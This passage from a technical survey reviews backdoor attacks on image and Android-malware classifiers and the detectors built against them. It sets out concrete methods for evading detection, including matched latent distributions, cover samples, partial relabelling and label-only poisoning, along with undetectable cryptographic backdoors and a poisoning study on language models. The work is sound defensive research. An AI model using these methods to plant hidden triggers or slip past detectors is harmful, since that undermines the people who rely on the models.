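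When Nguyen and Tran removed the diversity loss, the generator produced the same pattern for every image. The classifier then had to give identically triggered images the target label in one mode and their true labels in another. Training failed, and clean accuracy, ASR and cross-trigger accuracy all stayed at 10%. Nguyen and Tran blame the contradictory labels, but these can't be the whole explanation, because only a fifth of the training samples carried a trigger and the clean samples had consistent labels. Joint training of the two networks may have become unstable.

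Without cross-trigger training, ASR and clean accuracy stayed the same, but accuracy on images with another image's trigger fell to about 10%. Every trigger worked on every image, even though the patterns differed. Neural Cleanse detected this model easily, with an anomaly score of 9.43 against a threshold of 2, while the full attack stayed below the threshold. Evasion therefore requires both varied patterns and a classifier that rejects a pattern on the wrong image.

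On CIFAR-10, a trigger made for a different image lowers accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, and *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder* (2023) criticises the triggers for often not being exclusive to their own image. The triggers are also visible, and Nguyen and Tran concede that they look unnatural. Smoothing the image with a 5×5 filter reduced clean accuracy to 35.24% but left the attack success rate at 99.67%.

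Nguyen and Tran did not test detectors that search the training data, because their attacker trains the model and the customer never sees the data. Their results therefore do not show whether the triggered inputs were separate from clean ones in the latent space.

### Matching latent distributions directly

Doan, Lao and Li's *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification* (2021) uses a trigger that people can hardly see and also hides its trace in the latent space. A generator g adds noise to each image, T(x) = x + g(x), and can change no pixel by more than 0.01. To hide the latent trace, training minimizes an explicit distance between the latent representations of clean and triggered images, rather than using a discriminator.

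The distance is a form of the Wasserstein-2 distance. For two sets with the same number of points, this is the smallest root-mean-square distance over which one must move the points of one set to turn it into the other. In many dimensions it is expensive to compute. In one dimension it is easy: sort both sets and pair the smallest value with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on. If the sorted values are a₁ to a_n and b₁ to b_n, then

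W = √( (1/n) Σ (a_i − b_i)² )

A standard shortcut projects the points onto many random directions, computes W along each, and combines the results. It often takes 1,000 to 10,000 directions to get a reliable estimate, because many random directions reveal nothing about the difference between the sets. Doan and colleagues use only the directions that the classifier itself uses, the normalised weight vectors of its last layer. There is one for each of the K classes, and the penalty is

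R = √( (1/K) Σ W_k² )

where W_k is the distance along the weight vector of class k.

The classifier minimises a weighted sum of its losses on clean images, with their true labels, and on triggered images, with the target label. The generator minimises the loss on triggered images plus the penalty R, so the penalty acts on the trigger, whereas Tan and Shokri's acts on the classifier's weights. On the colour datasets, Doan and colleagues updated the two networks alternately for 50 epochs, then froze the generator and trained the classifier alone for another 450, because accuracy on clean images fell when they kept alternating.

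The attack success rate was 99% on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and TinyImageNet, and clean accuracy was about the same as for two earlier attacks with hard-to-see triggers. The table compares the adjusted Rand index under Activation Clustering with the results for an ordinary patch and for the discriminator.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary patch | Tan and Shokri | Doan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
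| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.979 | 0.182 | 0.038 |
| DenseNet, GTSRB | 0.997 | 0.271 | 0.014 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |
| VGG, GTSRB | 0.997 | 0.642 | 0.101 |

The clusters carry almost no information about the poison in three of the four settings, and little in the fourth. When Doan and colleagues left out R, triggered and clean samples formed clearly separate groups, so the faintness of the noise does not explain the result. They also compare attack success rates, reporting at least 99.7% for their own method and 74.3% to 96.2% for Tan and Shokri's. The comparison may be unfair, because Tan and Shokri measured the lower figures after filtering and retraining, and Doan and colleagues do not say whether they did the same.

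Spectral Signatures scores overlapped for 5,000 clean and 500 triggered samples, and so did the entropies under STRIP, though the paper shows both only as histograms. STRIP's blending probably defeats this trigger because it halves noise that is already very faint and changes the image for which the generator made the noise.

R can miss differences between distributions in the latent space, although Doan and colleagues state a theorem that it is a valid distance between them. On CIFAR-10, that space has 512 dimensions and R measures differences along only ten directions. If two groups differed only in a direction perpendicular to all ten, where a shift does not change the prediction, R would be zero. The low Rand indices suggest that no large difference of this kind remained in practice, but the objective does not prevent one, and a detector that searched those dimensions might find it.

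### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All three attacks evade particular detectors, and a better detector might catch them. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can rule out such detection in advance for some models, under assumptions common in cryptography.

In their definition, the dishonest trainer produces a model and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can flip the model's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish such models from honestly trained ones with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. Black-box undetectability assumes the observer can only submit inputs and read the outputs, while white-box undetectability assumes the observer sees every weight.

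One theorem shows that an attacker can backdoor a model trained by any procedure without detection by black-box observers, who can only query the model. It assumes that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. The attacker adds a digital signature check to the finished model. The check treats one part of the input as a message, which includes one bit for the desired answer, and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the model outputs the desired answer. Otherwise, it outputs its normal prediction. Nobody can efficiently forge a signature without the key, so an observer has almost no chance of finding an input that triggers the backdoor. Even someone who has seen many triggered inputs cannot make a new one. The theorem does not guarantee that the check stays hidden from someone who examines the network's structure.

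The white-box theorem covers a much narrower class, random Fourier features. These are networks with one hidden layer, whose units compute

cos(2π(g_i·x + b_i))

The honest algorithm draws the vectors g_i from a Gaussian distribution and the offsets b_i at random, keeps both fixed, and trains only the output weights. The attacker runs the same algorithm on the client's data, except that the vectors come from a distribution that looks Gaussian but contains a hidden direction. Adding the key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses its sign. The model's answer is the sign of a weighted sum of these cosines, so it reverses too.

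To detect this backdoor, an observer would have to distinguish the two distributions, a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. Earlier work showed that this problem is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The theorem assumes that the lattice problem is hard in the worst case, an assumption that also underlies post-quantum cryptography. Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE therefore could not detect the backdoor without also solving the lattice problem. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. This construction assumes that a different problem, sparse principal component analysis, is hard.

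The white-box backdoors are easy to copy, because anyone who sees an image before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. The proofs also do not cover the usual way of training deep networks, in which gradient descent changes the random initial weights of every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive such training.

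The definition also gives the observer models but no triggered inputs. Detectors such as STRIP examine the inputs themselves, and the theorems do not establish that triggered inputs look normal. With random Fourier features, the key reverses the sign of every hidden unit, so the latent representation of a triggered input is roughly the negative of the original one. The proof shows that a backdoor can be undetectable in the model, but it does not establish whether such representations would stand out among clean ones.

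### Why the results do not extend to data poisoning

These results show that an attacker who trains the model can build an effective backdoor without producing the low entropy that STRIP detects or the latent clusters that the early filters rely on. For some simple models, detecting a backdoor from the weights alone is infeasible if the cryptographic assumptions hold.

An attacker who can only poison training data cannot add a discriminator to the victim's loss function or choose the random numbers in the victim's training run. The attacker could still generate triggered images with a private copy of Nguyen and Tran's or Doan and colleagues' system and submit them as training data. But both systems train the classifier and the generator together. Doan and colleagues did train the classifier alone for 450 epochs, but they started from weights that had already adapted to the trigger, so those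 epochs do not show how a network trained from scratch would represent the same images.

Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that data poisoning could meet their standard, because backdoors planted that way would probably be detectable. They based this conjecture on one detector, Spectral Signatures, and their standard is far stricter than evading the detectors in use.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a related limit for backdoors whose trigger rule, which decides which inputs count as triggered, reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned samples. Any training procedure that installs such a backdoor also learns the rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure to reconstruct the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install the backdoor. In experiments with four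 language models, the attacker and defender both learned a rule that depended on one secret position in a list of numbers, with accuracies between 85% and 94%. When the rule depended on secret weights for all 16 positions, both stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

Kaneko's result applies to reconstruction, not detection, and requires the defender to already have representative examples of triggered inputs. It rules out cryptographic protection for this kind of poisoning, but a poisoned dataset could still produce a backdoor without the usual entropy or latent-space traces. Qi and colleagues set out to show this in 2022 with poison-only attacks.

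## Triggers that work only on chosen classes, 2021 to 2022

Gao and colleagues' threat model for STRIP excluded source-specific triggers, which work only on inputs from chosen classes. In *Demon in the Variant* (2019, presented at USENIX Security in 2021), Tang, Wang and colleagues showed that an attacker can create such a trigger by data poisoning alone. Their attack, TaCT (targeted contamination attack), evaded both STRIP and Activation Clustering. They also designed a detector, SCAn (statistical contamination analyzer), to catch it.

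### Cover samples

Poisoning images from a single class does not confine the trigger to that class. Tang and colleagues put a small box on 200 traffic signs of one class in GTSRB, 0.5% of the training set, and labelled them as the target class. The trained model assigned 99.6% of triggered signs from that class to the target class, but also 54.6% of triggered signs across all classes. When they put the box on random images that belonged to no class, the model assigned at least 98.7% of them to the target class, because it had learned to respond to the box largely regardless of the image underneath.

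TaCT corrects this with cover samples, which are triggered images from other classes that keep their true labels. The attacker mixes them with payload samples, the triggered images labelled as the target class. Suppose the attacker wants only trucks to turn into birds, and uses cats and ships as cover:

| Training image | Label |
|---|---|
| Truck without trigger | truck |
| Truck with trigger (payload sample) | bird |
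| Cat with trigger (cover sample) | cat |
| Ship with trigger (cover sample) | ship |

To fit all four rows, the model must output "bird" only when an image has both the trigger and the features of a truck. Outputting "bird" for every image with the trigger would get the triggered cats and ships wrong, and outputting it for every truck would get the clean trucks wrong.

The model learns this rule from few cover samples. On GTSRB, payload samples made up 2% of the training data. Adding 0.1% of cover samples, about 40 images, limited misclassification of triggered signs outside the source class to 12.1%. With 1% of cover samples, the figure was 4.7%, while the trigger still worked on 98.0% of signs from the source class. Clean accuracy was 96.5%, about the same as without a backdoor.

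A made-up example with class scores shows why such a trigger is fragile under blending. Suppose a clean image scores 5 for its own class and 0 for every other class. An ordinary trigger might add 6 to the "bird" score, which is enough to make "bird" the top class on any image. A source-specific trigger might add 3 to "bird" and subtract 3 from "truck". A triggered truck then scores 3 for "bird" and 2 for "truck", while a triggered cat still scores 5 for "cat" and 3 for "bird".

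If we blend each triggered truck half and half with a clean cat, we can assume that the scores average. With the ordinary trigger, "bird" then gets 3 and "truck" and "cat" get 2.5 each, so the model still predicts "bird". With the source-specific trigger, "bird" gets 1.5 and "cat" gets 2.5, so the model predicts "cat".

### Results against existing detectors

Tang and colleagues tested several detectors on GTSRB and CIFAR-10. On GTSRB, they used 800 payload samples from one class and 400 cover samples from two others. On CIFAR-10, they used 1,000 payload samples and 1,500 cover samples from three classes. The table gives each detector's false alarms when its threshold is set to catch 95% of what it should. A false alarm is a flagged clean input for STRIP and a flagged clean class for the other detectors.

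| Detector | GTSRB, ordinary trigger | GTSRB, TaCT | CIFAR-10, ordinary trigger | CIFAR-10, TaCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 1.8% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |
| Activation Clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.4% | 92.5% |
| SCAn | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |

STRIP did better on CIFAR-10, which Tang and colleagues attribute to its smaller number of classes. Roughly one blend in ten mixes the input with another image of the source class, and that image supplies the features the trigger needs. This happens less often with the 43 classes of GTSRB. Tang and colleagues also gave STRIP an unrealistic advantage by revealing the source class and blending inputs only with images from it. The false alarm rate fell to 54.2% on GTSRB and 11.3% on CIFAR-10, still too high for practical use. They think blending destroys some of the source-class features even when both images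 show the same class.

The evidence that TaCT hides the latent-space trace is weaker. Tang and colleagues plotted the target class's representations along the two directions in which they varied most, and the payload samples overlapped with the clean ones. But the two groups could still be far apart in another direction, and SCAn did separate them using the same kind of representations. Tang and colleagues also left out their results for Spectral Signatures, saying only that it resembles Activation Clustering and is likewise ineffective.

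### How SCAn separates the two groups

SCAn treats each latent representation r as the sum of two parts:

r = μ + ε

The class part μ is the same for every member of a class, and the variation part ε differs from image to image. In face recognition, μ represents the person and ε the pose, lighting and expression. Tang and colleagues assume that ε follows the same distribution in every clean class, since people smile and turn their heads in much the same ways. Clean images from all classes can therefore show how much variation to expect within any one class. A poisoned class does not fit this description because it contains two class parts, one for real birds and one for triggered trucks.

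The defender needs a small set of clean images and proceeds as follows:

1. Use the clean images to estimate S, the covariance matrix of ε. It records how strongly members of the same class normally differ in each direction.
2. Take one class of the training set, split its samples into two groups at random, and estimate the groups' centres μ₁ and μ₂.
3. Compute v = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), the direction that best separates the groups given the normal variation. Project every sample onto v and reassign it according to the side of the midpoint on which it falls. Repeat from the estimation of the centres until the groups stop changing.
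4. Measure how much better two centres fit the class than one. Let D(r, m) = (r − m)ᵀS⁻¹(r − m), the squared distance from r to a centre m relative to normal variation. The improvement J is the sum over all samples of D(r, μ) − D(r, μ_j), where μ is the single centre of the class and μ_j the centre of the sample's own group.
5. Compare J across classes, because a second centre improves the fit of clean classes too. Flag a class if its J is more than about 7.4 times as far from the median as is typical, where the typical distance is a scaled median of all the classes' distances.

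The matrix S is the main advantage over k-means. Suppose members of a class normally differ by 10 units in one direction and by 0.1 in another. A shift of 1 unit would go unnoticed in the first direction but would be ten times the normal variation in the second. K-means gives a unit the same weight in both directions, and a plot of the directions with the most variation omits the second one.

SCAn still worked when the clean images made up only 0.3% of the dataset, and when up to 17% of them were contaminated. Tang and colleagues also tried to evade it by repeatedly adjusting the trigger to lower the target class's score, but after 10,000 rounds, which took a month on two graphics processors, the score had not fallen meaningfully. That attack changed only the trigger, not the number of payload samples or the choice of cover samples.

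The comparison with the median assumes that most classes are clean. An attacker could plant many triggers with different target classes. With clean images equal to 1% of the training set, SCAn began to miss poisoned classes at eight triggers. But when Tang and colleagues targeted more than half of the roughly 1,000 classes of ILSVRC2012, a large set of photographs, attack success fell from 99.3% to 58.4% and clean accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1%. SCAn also assumes that all classes vary alike, which is only approximately true. In a face dataset, people with both baby and adult photographs received higher scores than other clean classes, though still well below the poisoned ones.

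### Stronger detectors find the payload samples

Qi and colleagues tested TaCT on CIFAR-10 with 150 payload and 150 cover samples. The older detectors again did poorly. Activation Clustering removed 33.1% of the payload samples, and the attack success rate after retraining was still 65.2%. Spectral Signatures removed 62.9%, and the success rate was still 96.4%. SPECTRE and SCAn both removed every payload sample, but SPECTRE also removed 0.2% of the clean data and SCAn 4.9%. TaCT's silhouette score was 0.29, slightly higher than the 0.26 of the blended trigger, which uses no cover samples.

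Qi and colleagues repeated the test against SPECTRE with 50 and 100 payload samples to see whether a smaller attack would escape detection. They also built a version with four asymmetric triggers, which are weaker in the training data than at test time. Each poisoned image contained only one of the four.

| Attack | Measure | 50 payload samples | 100 payload samples | 150 payload samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
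| TaCT | ASR before defence | 93.9% | 96.9% | 95.1% |
| TaCT | Removed by SPECTRE | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TaCT with four weakened triggers | ASR before defence | 95.4% | 100% | 100% |
| TaCT with four weakened triggers | Removed by SPECTRE | 90.0% | 95.0% | 99.3% |

Even in the attacker's best case, SPECTRE removed all but five of the 50 payload samples, and it never removed more than 0.2% of the clean data. A source-specific trigger alone therefore does not hide a backdoor, at least on CIFAR-10.

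The score example suggests why. The source-specific trigger changes the outcome only for trucks, but it adds 3 to "bird" and subtracts 3 from "truck" for every image. As with an ordinary trigger, the payload samples therefore share a shift that clean birds lack. The cover samples share it too, but they are labelled "cat" and "ship", so they are outside the class the detector is examining. The payload samples also all began as trucks, and training doesn't force the network to discard their remaining truck features. Cover samples stop the trigger from dominating every image, the effect that STRIP and Neural Cleanse are designed to detect, but they don't require a triggered truck to have the representation of a real bird. For their own attack, Qi and colleagues instead drew correctly labelled triggered samples at random from all classes.

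These detection figures are upper bounds. Qi and colleagues trained models with and without data augmentation, such as random flips and crops of the training images, and reported whichever result was better for the defender. A real defender would not know in advance whether augmentation would improve detection.

On GTSRB, with payload samples at 0.3% of the training data, SPECTRE, SCAn and Activation Clustering removed none of them. SPECTRE also removed none of the blended poison, so the cover samples can't fully explain its failure. SCAn had succeeded on GTSRB in Tang and colleagues' tests, but with payload samples at 2%, so it may need more poison to work. Spectral Signatures removed 97.5% of the payload samples, but also 17.8% of the clean data. This result is hard to interpret because the method deletes a fixed quota of samples, which can be a large share of a small class.

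### Protecting one malware family

*Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) applied selective triggers to classifiers that label Android apps as benign or malicious. Antivirus companies retrain such classifiers on apps collected from the public, so attackers can submit poisoned data. Earlier attackers planted triggers that made any malware look benign. Yang and colleagues reasoned that malware authors care only about their own malware, and that a backdoor limited to one family would be harder to detect.

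In their attack, the attacker adds the trigger to a few benign apps, which keep their correct "benign" label, and submits them without any cover samples. The trigger is a set of app features that the attacker switches on, and the choice of features makes the attack selective. To choose them, the attacker alternates between adjusting the trigger and retraining a private copy of the classifier with it. The attacker adjusts the trigger so that it makes the chosen family look benign, leaves other malware looking malicious, and stays small. The resulting trigger should complement features that the family already has, so that it works only in combination with them.

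Yang and colleagues used about 150,000 apps, including 14,775 malware samples from 400 families, and poisoned 0.1% of the training set. Across ten families, the trigger made 74.2% to 97.9% of the chosen family's samples look benign, but also 8.7% to 66.3% of other malware. Triggers were least selective for families that closely resembled other malware. The attack also worked when the trigger was built from code in real benign apps, which matters because a trigger is useless if it breaks the malware. For the Mobisec family, this version succeeded on 92.5% of the family's samples and 13.3% of other malware.

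STRIP reached an AUC of 0.801 against an ordinary trigger, but only 0.396 to 0.486 against the selective trigger for three families. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. At a false rejection rate of 15%, STRIP missed 33.5% of inputs with the ordinary trigger and at least 88.3% of those with the selective one.

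This drop probably exaggerates the benefit of selectivity. Yang and colleagues tested 2,000 triggered apps per family, both malicious and benign, but the three families had only 48, 142 and 210 samples. Unless they reused samples many times, most of the triggered apps came from outside the chosen family, where the trigger should have no effect for STRIP to detect. STRIP was also poorly suited to the task. An app has about 50 active features out of 10,000, so combining the features of two apps produces an unusual input that can raise the entropy even when a trigger is present.

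The results against MNTD are more informative because this detector examines whole models. It uses a classifier trained on thousands of small models to tell clean ones from backdoored ones. Its AUC was 0.960 for the ordinary trigger and at most 0.557 for the selective ones. However, the trigger that worked on 66.3% of other malware also evaded MNTD. Selectivity may therefore matter less than other features of the attack, such as the optimised choice of trigger. Activation Clustering failed because it split the malware class into very unequal clusters even in clean models, so it would have flagged a class that contained no poison.

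### What the attacker gives up

Success rates for source-specific attacks usually count only triggered inputs from the chosen class, which makes them higher than the standard ASR, which counts triggered inputs from all non-target classes. On GTSRB, TaCT succeeds on 98.0% of triggered inputs from the source class and 4.7% of those from other classes, so its standard ASR would be about 7% if the 42 non-target classes were equally common.

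Whether this loss matters depends on the attacker's goal. Tang and colleagues give the example of a dishonest system administrator who wants a face-recognition system to identify him as the chief executive. He only needs the trigger to work on his own face, and benefits if it does nothing for anyone else. The same kind of trigger would be nearly useless to someone who wants to disrupt traffic by making any road sign unreadable. The attacker also has to choose the source class before the victim trains the model, and cannot switch later without poisoning the data again.

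Malware authors face a similar choice. For Airpush, the largest of the ten families, the trigger worked on 74.2% of the family and 12.3% of other malware. Yang and colleagues changed the weights in the trigger's loss function, which raised success on Airpush to 90.8% but also raised success on other malware to 42.3%.

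## Relabelling only part of the triggered data, 2022 to 2023

In February 2022, Peng and colleagues proposed an attack that evades STRIP by lowering the model's confidence. Its trigger works on every class, unlike a source-specific trigger, which evades STRIP by working on fewer inputs. Explicit soft labels also lower confidence, but this attack uses ordinary labels, which any outside contributor can submit.

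Peng, Xiong and colleagues argue that earlier attackers made their backdoors easy to detect by giving every triggered sample the target label, which trains the model to predict that label with almost complete confidence whenever the trigger is present. In their attack, each triggered sample gets the target label only with probability p and otherwise keeps its true label. They later retitled the paper *Under-confidence Backdoors Are Resilient and Stealthy Backdoors*, and its abstract still opens with the same argument about overfitting. The figures below come from the February 2022 version.

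### A soft label made from ordinary labels

Suppose an attacker puts the trigger on 100 similar trucks, labels 60 of them "bird" and leaves the other 40 as "truck". The cross-entropy loss for an ordinary label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that class. The average loss over the 100 images is therefore

−0.6 log p_bird − 0.4 log p_truck

A soft label of 0.6 for "bird" and 0.4 for "truck" would produce the same loss. If the model cannot tell which trucks the attacker relabelled, it minimises the loss by predicting those probabilities. But a large network can memorise each training image's label, and it is unclear from this argument how it would treat new triggered images.

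The right value of p depends on the image. Let a be the probability that a clean model gives to the target class before the attacker adds the trigger, and b the probability that the attacker wants afterwards. With probability a, the image counts as a member of the target class already, and its label stays as it is. With probability 1 − a it belongs to another class, and the attacker changes its label with probability p. The total probability of a target label is

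b = a + (1 − a)p

and solving for p gives p = (b − a)/(1 − a). If the attacker wants b = 0.6 and the image looks nothing like the target class, then a = 0 and p = 0.6. If the clean model is already split, with a = 0.5, then p = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A fixed p would be too low for some images and needlessly high for others.

The attacker estimates a by training a private model on clean data. Peng and colleagues then set b to 0.1 above the private model's highest class probability for the image, capped at 0.6. An image whose leading class has a probability of 0.4 gets b = 0.5, while any image the private model classifies confidently gets 0.6. The share of triggered samples that keep their true labels therefore varies from image to image. Qi and colleagues later fixed this share in advance as the conservatism ratio.

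Partial relabelling leaves all the probability not given to the target on the true class, whereas Ali and colleagues' soft label with ε = 0.4 spreads it evenly over the nine other classes. With their label, the target's score leads each of the others by 1.8. With partial relabelling at b = 0.6, it leads the true class's score by only ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, so slight differences between images could reverse the prediction.

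The entropy is also much lower, at 0.97 bits compared with 2.87. Gao and colleagues measured a mean of about 1 bit for clean CIFAR-10 inputs under STRIP, but the close match is a coincidence because they measured blended images and the 0.97 bits is for an intact one. Even so, a detector that also flagged abnormally high entropy would probably detect less here than with the soft labels of Ali and colleagues.

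### Stacking several triggers

Peng and colleagues found that a single trigger of this kind may not work well enough. Their remedy is to plant several at once, each with its own pattern and its own random choice of images, and to put more than one on the input at test time. Their second theorem gives the expected result. If k triggers each change the label with probability p, the label survives only if all k leave it alone, which has probability (1 − p)^k. The target probability becomes

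b' = a + (1 − a)[1 − (1 − p)^k]

The table shows this formula applied to an image with a = 0 and p = 0.6, assuming that the rest of the probability stays on the true class.

| Active triggers | Expected target probability | Target's lead over the true class | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.97 bits |
| 2 | 0.84 | 1.7 | 0.63 bits |
| 3 | 0.94 | 2.7 | 0.34 bits |
| 4 | 0.97 | 3.6 | 0.17 bits |

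With four triggers, the expected confidence is almost as high as with an ordinary backdoor. The attacker can choose how many triggers to use for each input after the victim has trained the model. Using more makes the attack more likely to succeed, but it also raises the model's confidence, which the attack was designed to keep low.

The theorem describes how labels would be distributed if training images carried several triggers, but in the experiments they almost never did. Each trigger was added to 1% of the training images. If the images for each trigger were chosen independently, about five of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 would carry a given pair of triggers, and almost certainly none would carry all four. The network therefore has to extrapolate from images with one trigger, and its outputs are not guaranteed to match the formula.

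The model's confidence could rise much faster. If "truck" leads "bird" by 5 on a clean truck image, one trigger must shift the scores by 5.4 in favour of "bird" to give it a probability of 0.6. If a second trigger shifts them by another 5.4, "bird" leads by 5.8 and its probability is about 0.997, compared with the theorem's 0.84.

In the experiments, the average target probability was about 50% with one active trigger and generally rose with each additional trigger. With ordinary labels, it was always close to 100%. ASR also rose with the number of triggers, and usually needed two to reach a level Peng and colleagues considered acceptable.

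### Results against STRIP and Neural Cleanse

Peng and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CelebA, a set of face photographs that they divided into eight classes. They used three types of trigger: a small checkerboard patch in one corner, a pattern of faint stripes over the whole image, and a slight warping of the image. For each type they made four versions, such as one patch for each corner, and put each version on 1% of the training images. For comparison, they put the most effective of the four on 4% of the images and gave all of those images the target label.

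With all four triggers active, partial relabelling had an attack success rate of at least 94.3% in all twelve combinations of dataset and trigger, and above 98% in ten of them. With ordinary labels, the success rate was always at least 98.9%. Clean accuracy differed by less than 0.6 percentage points between the two attacks.

The next table gives STRIP's false acceptance rate at a false rejection rate of 1%.

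| Dataset | Patch: ordinary labels | Patch: partial relabelling | Stripes: ordinary labels | Stripes: partial relabelling | Warping: ordinary labels | Warping: partial relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 99.6% | 0% | 100% | 1.8% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.1% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| GTSRB | 0.2% | 98.85% | 82.5% | 100% | 68.0% | 100% |
| CelebA | 0% | 98.8% | 19.5% | 99.95% | 27.75% | 100% |

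The patch on GTSRB gives one of the clearest contrasts, from 0.2% to 98.85%. The CIFAR-10 results are weak evidence about the attack, because STRIP already missed at least 97% of triggered inputs when all the labels were ordinary. Peng and colleagues found that triggered inputs had a much lower mean entropy than clean ones, but quite a few clean inputs had low entropy too. A threshold that rejected only 1% of clean inputs therefore had to be very low, and nearly all the triggered inputs passed. The STRIP team had caught every triggered input on the same dataset with a different network. A defender willing to reject more clean inputs might have caught many of the ordinary attacks here as well.

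More seriously, Peng and colleagues report measuring ASR with all four triggers, but they do not state how many were active in the STRIP tests. If they used one, the high success rates and the high false acceptance rates come from different numbers of triggers, and some of the inputs that passed STRIP would be harmless because one trigger often fails to produce the target class. If they used four, the evasion would be more impressive but harder to explain, since stacking triggers restores much of the confidence.

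An attacker needs inputs that pass the detector and also produce the target class. For the GTSRB patch, at least 98.85% of triggered inputs did both if the success and evasion figures both refer to four triggers. Otherwise, the figures cannot be combined, and the table would have to show success and evasion together for each number of triggers.

The two attacks also differ in the number of poisoned images per trigger. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary attack had 2,000 images with one trigger, all labelled as the target class. Partial relabelling had 500 images per trigger. If the attacker draws them evenly from the ten classes, about 450 come from other classes, and p = 0.6 relabels roughly 270 of those. Each trigger therefore has far fewer images labelled as the target class, which could by itself weaken the backdoor and raise the entropy. For patches, this is probably not the main cause. Qi and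 colleagues used only 150 patch samples with ordinary labels on CIFAR-10, and STRIP still found all of them, although it was allowed to reject 10% of clean inputs. For stripes and warping, a test with ordinary labels on 1% of the images would help to separate the effect of having fewer poisoned images from the effect of partial relabelling.

Neural Cleanse gave more modest results. Its anomaly score exceeded the usual threshold of 2 in seven of the twelve combinations with ordinary labels and in three with partial relabelling. All three involved the patch, whose score on GTSRB, for example, fell from 5.94 to 3.83.

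Peng and colleagues attribute the lower scores to how the detector reconstructs a trigger. It searches for a small pattern that also gives a low loss for predicting the target class. When even the true trigger produces only moderate confidence, that loss stays high, so the search enlarges the pattern to reduce it. A larger pattern looks less suspicious, and in several cases the target class no longer had the smallest one.

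They tested no detector that searches latent representations, and low confidence alone does not place triggered samples among clean ones.

### Backdoors from labels alone

Partial relabelling still requires the attacker to submit images with the trigger on them. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only labels, without altering any image. The paper considers companies that collect their own images and pay anonymous online workers to label them. A group of dishonest workers could change some of the labels, and the trigger would first appear at test time.

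Their attack, FLIP, makes training on clean images with altered labels resemble training on triggered images. In the main experiments the attacker wants triggered trucks to become deer, and proceeds in three steps:

1. Train private "expert" models with an ordinary backdoor. For CIFAR-10, this means adding a triggered copy of all 5,000 trucks with the label "deer". Save the experts' weights regularly during training.
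2. Pick a saved set of weights θ and take one training step on the batch that the expert used, which gives θ'. Go back to θ and take another step on the same batch, but with clean versions of the triggered images and with adjustable soft labels, which gives φ'. Adjust the labels to reduce the distance between the two results, and repeat with other saved weights.
3. Convert the soft labels to ordinary ones. Score each image by how far the strongest wrong class exceeds the true class, and change the labels of the m images with the highest scores.

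The distance in the second step is

L = ‖θ' − φ'‖² / ‖θ' − θ‖²

The denominator keeps the large steps of early training from dominating. If L were zero at every step, a model trained on the clean images with the soft labels would be identical to the expert, including its backdoor. In practice the match is imperfect, and rounding the labels makes it worse.

The table shows results for a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10. Success is the share of triggered trucks that the model classifies as deer, so it is not the standard ASR. The clean accuracy is for the stripes, which are visually subtle.

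| Changed labels | Clean accuracy | Success, stripes | Success, patches in all four corners | Success, three altered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 150 | 92.3% | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% |
| 300 | 92.1% | 54.9% | 95.3% | 6.0% |
| 500 | 91.7% | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 | 90.7% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% |
| 1,500 | 89.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% |

A model that called all trucks deer would also score well on this measure, even if it ignored the trigger. Jha and colleagues saw this when they relabelled randomly chosen trucks as deer. With 1,000 changed labels, the success rate with the stripes was only 16.2%. With 5,000, every truck in the training set, it rose to 94.9%, but clean accuracy fell to 83.0%, about what one would expect from a model that could no longer recognise one of its ten classes.

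FLIP's stripes pass this check. With 1,000 changed labels, clean accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points. Even if all of that loss came from trucks, which make up a tenth of the test set, it would account for only about 17% of trucks, far below the 99.4% success rate. The three-pixel trigger fails the check because clean accuracy fell by 2.6 points at 1,000 changed labels, which could account for its entire success rate of 21.2%. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that FLIP failed to find a strong attack for this trigger, and there may be no real backdoor in that case.

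The attack was weaker but still worked when Jha and colleagues put the trigger on images from every class instead of only trucks. Success also varied between networks: with stripes and 1,500 changed labels, it was 82.4% on a ResNet-18 and 69.5% on a VGG. However, the attacker does not need to know the victim's network. Labels designed for a ResNet-32 reached 98% success when used to train a ResNet-18, more than labels designed for the ResNet-18. When similar labels were used to retrain only the last layer of a large pretrained vision transformer, success was about 40%. Knowing the training images matters more, and the attack weakens as the attacker knows a smaller share of them.

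Jha and colleagues tested three filters that search latent representations. FLIP almost completely evaded the filters based on k-means and principal components, the methods behind Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures. SPECTRE removed all the mislabelled images. None of those images carried a trigger, so SPECTRE must have found them by their ordinary content or by what the network had learned from their false labels. In a plot along two principal directions, the same images had begun to merge with the target class, much as TaCT's payload samples had.

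### Poisoned soft labels in distillation

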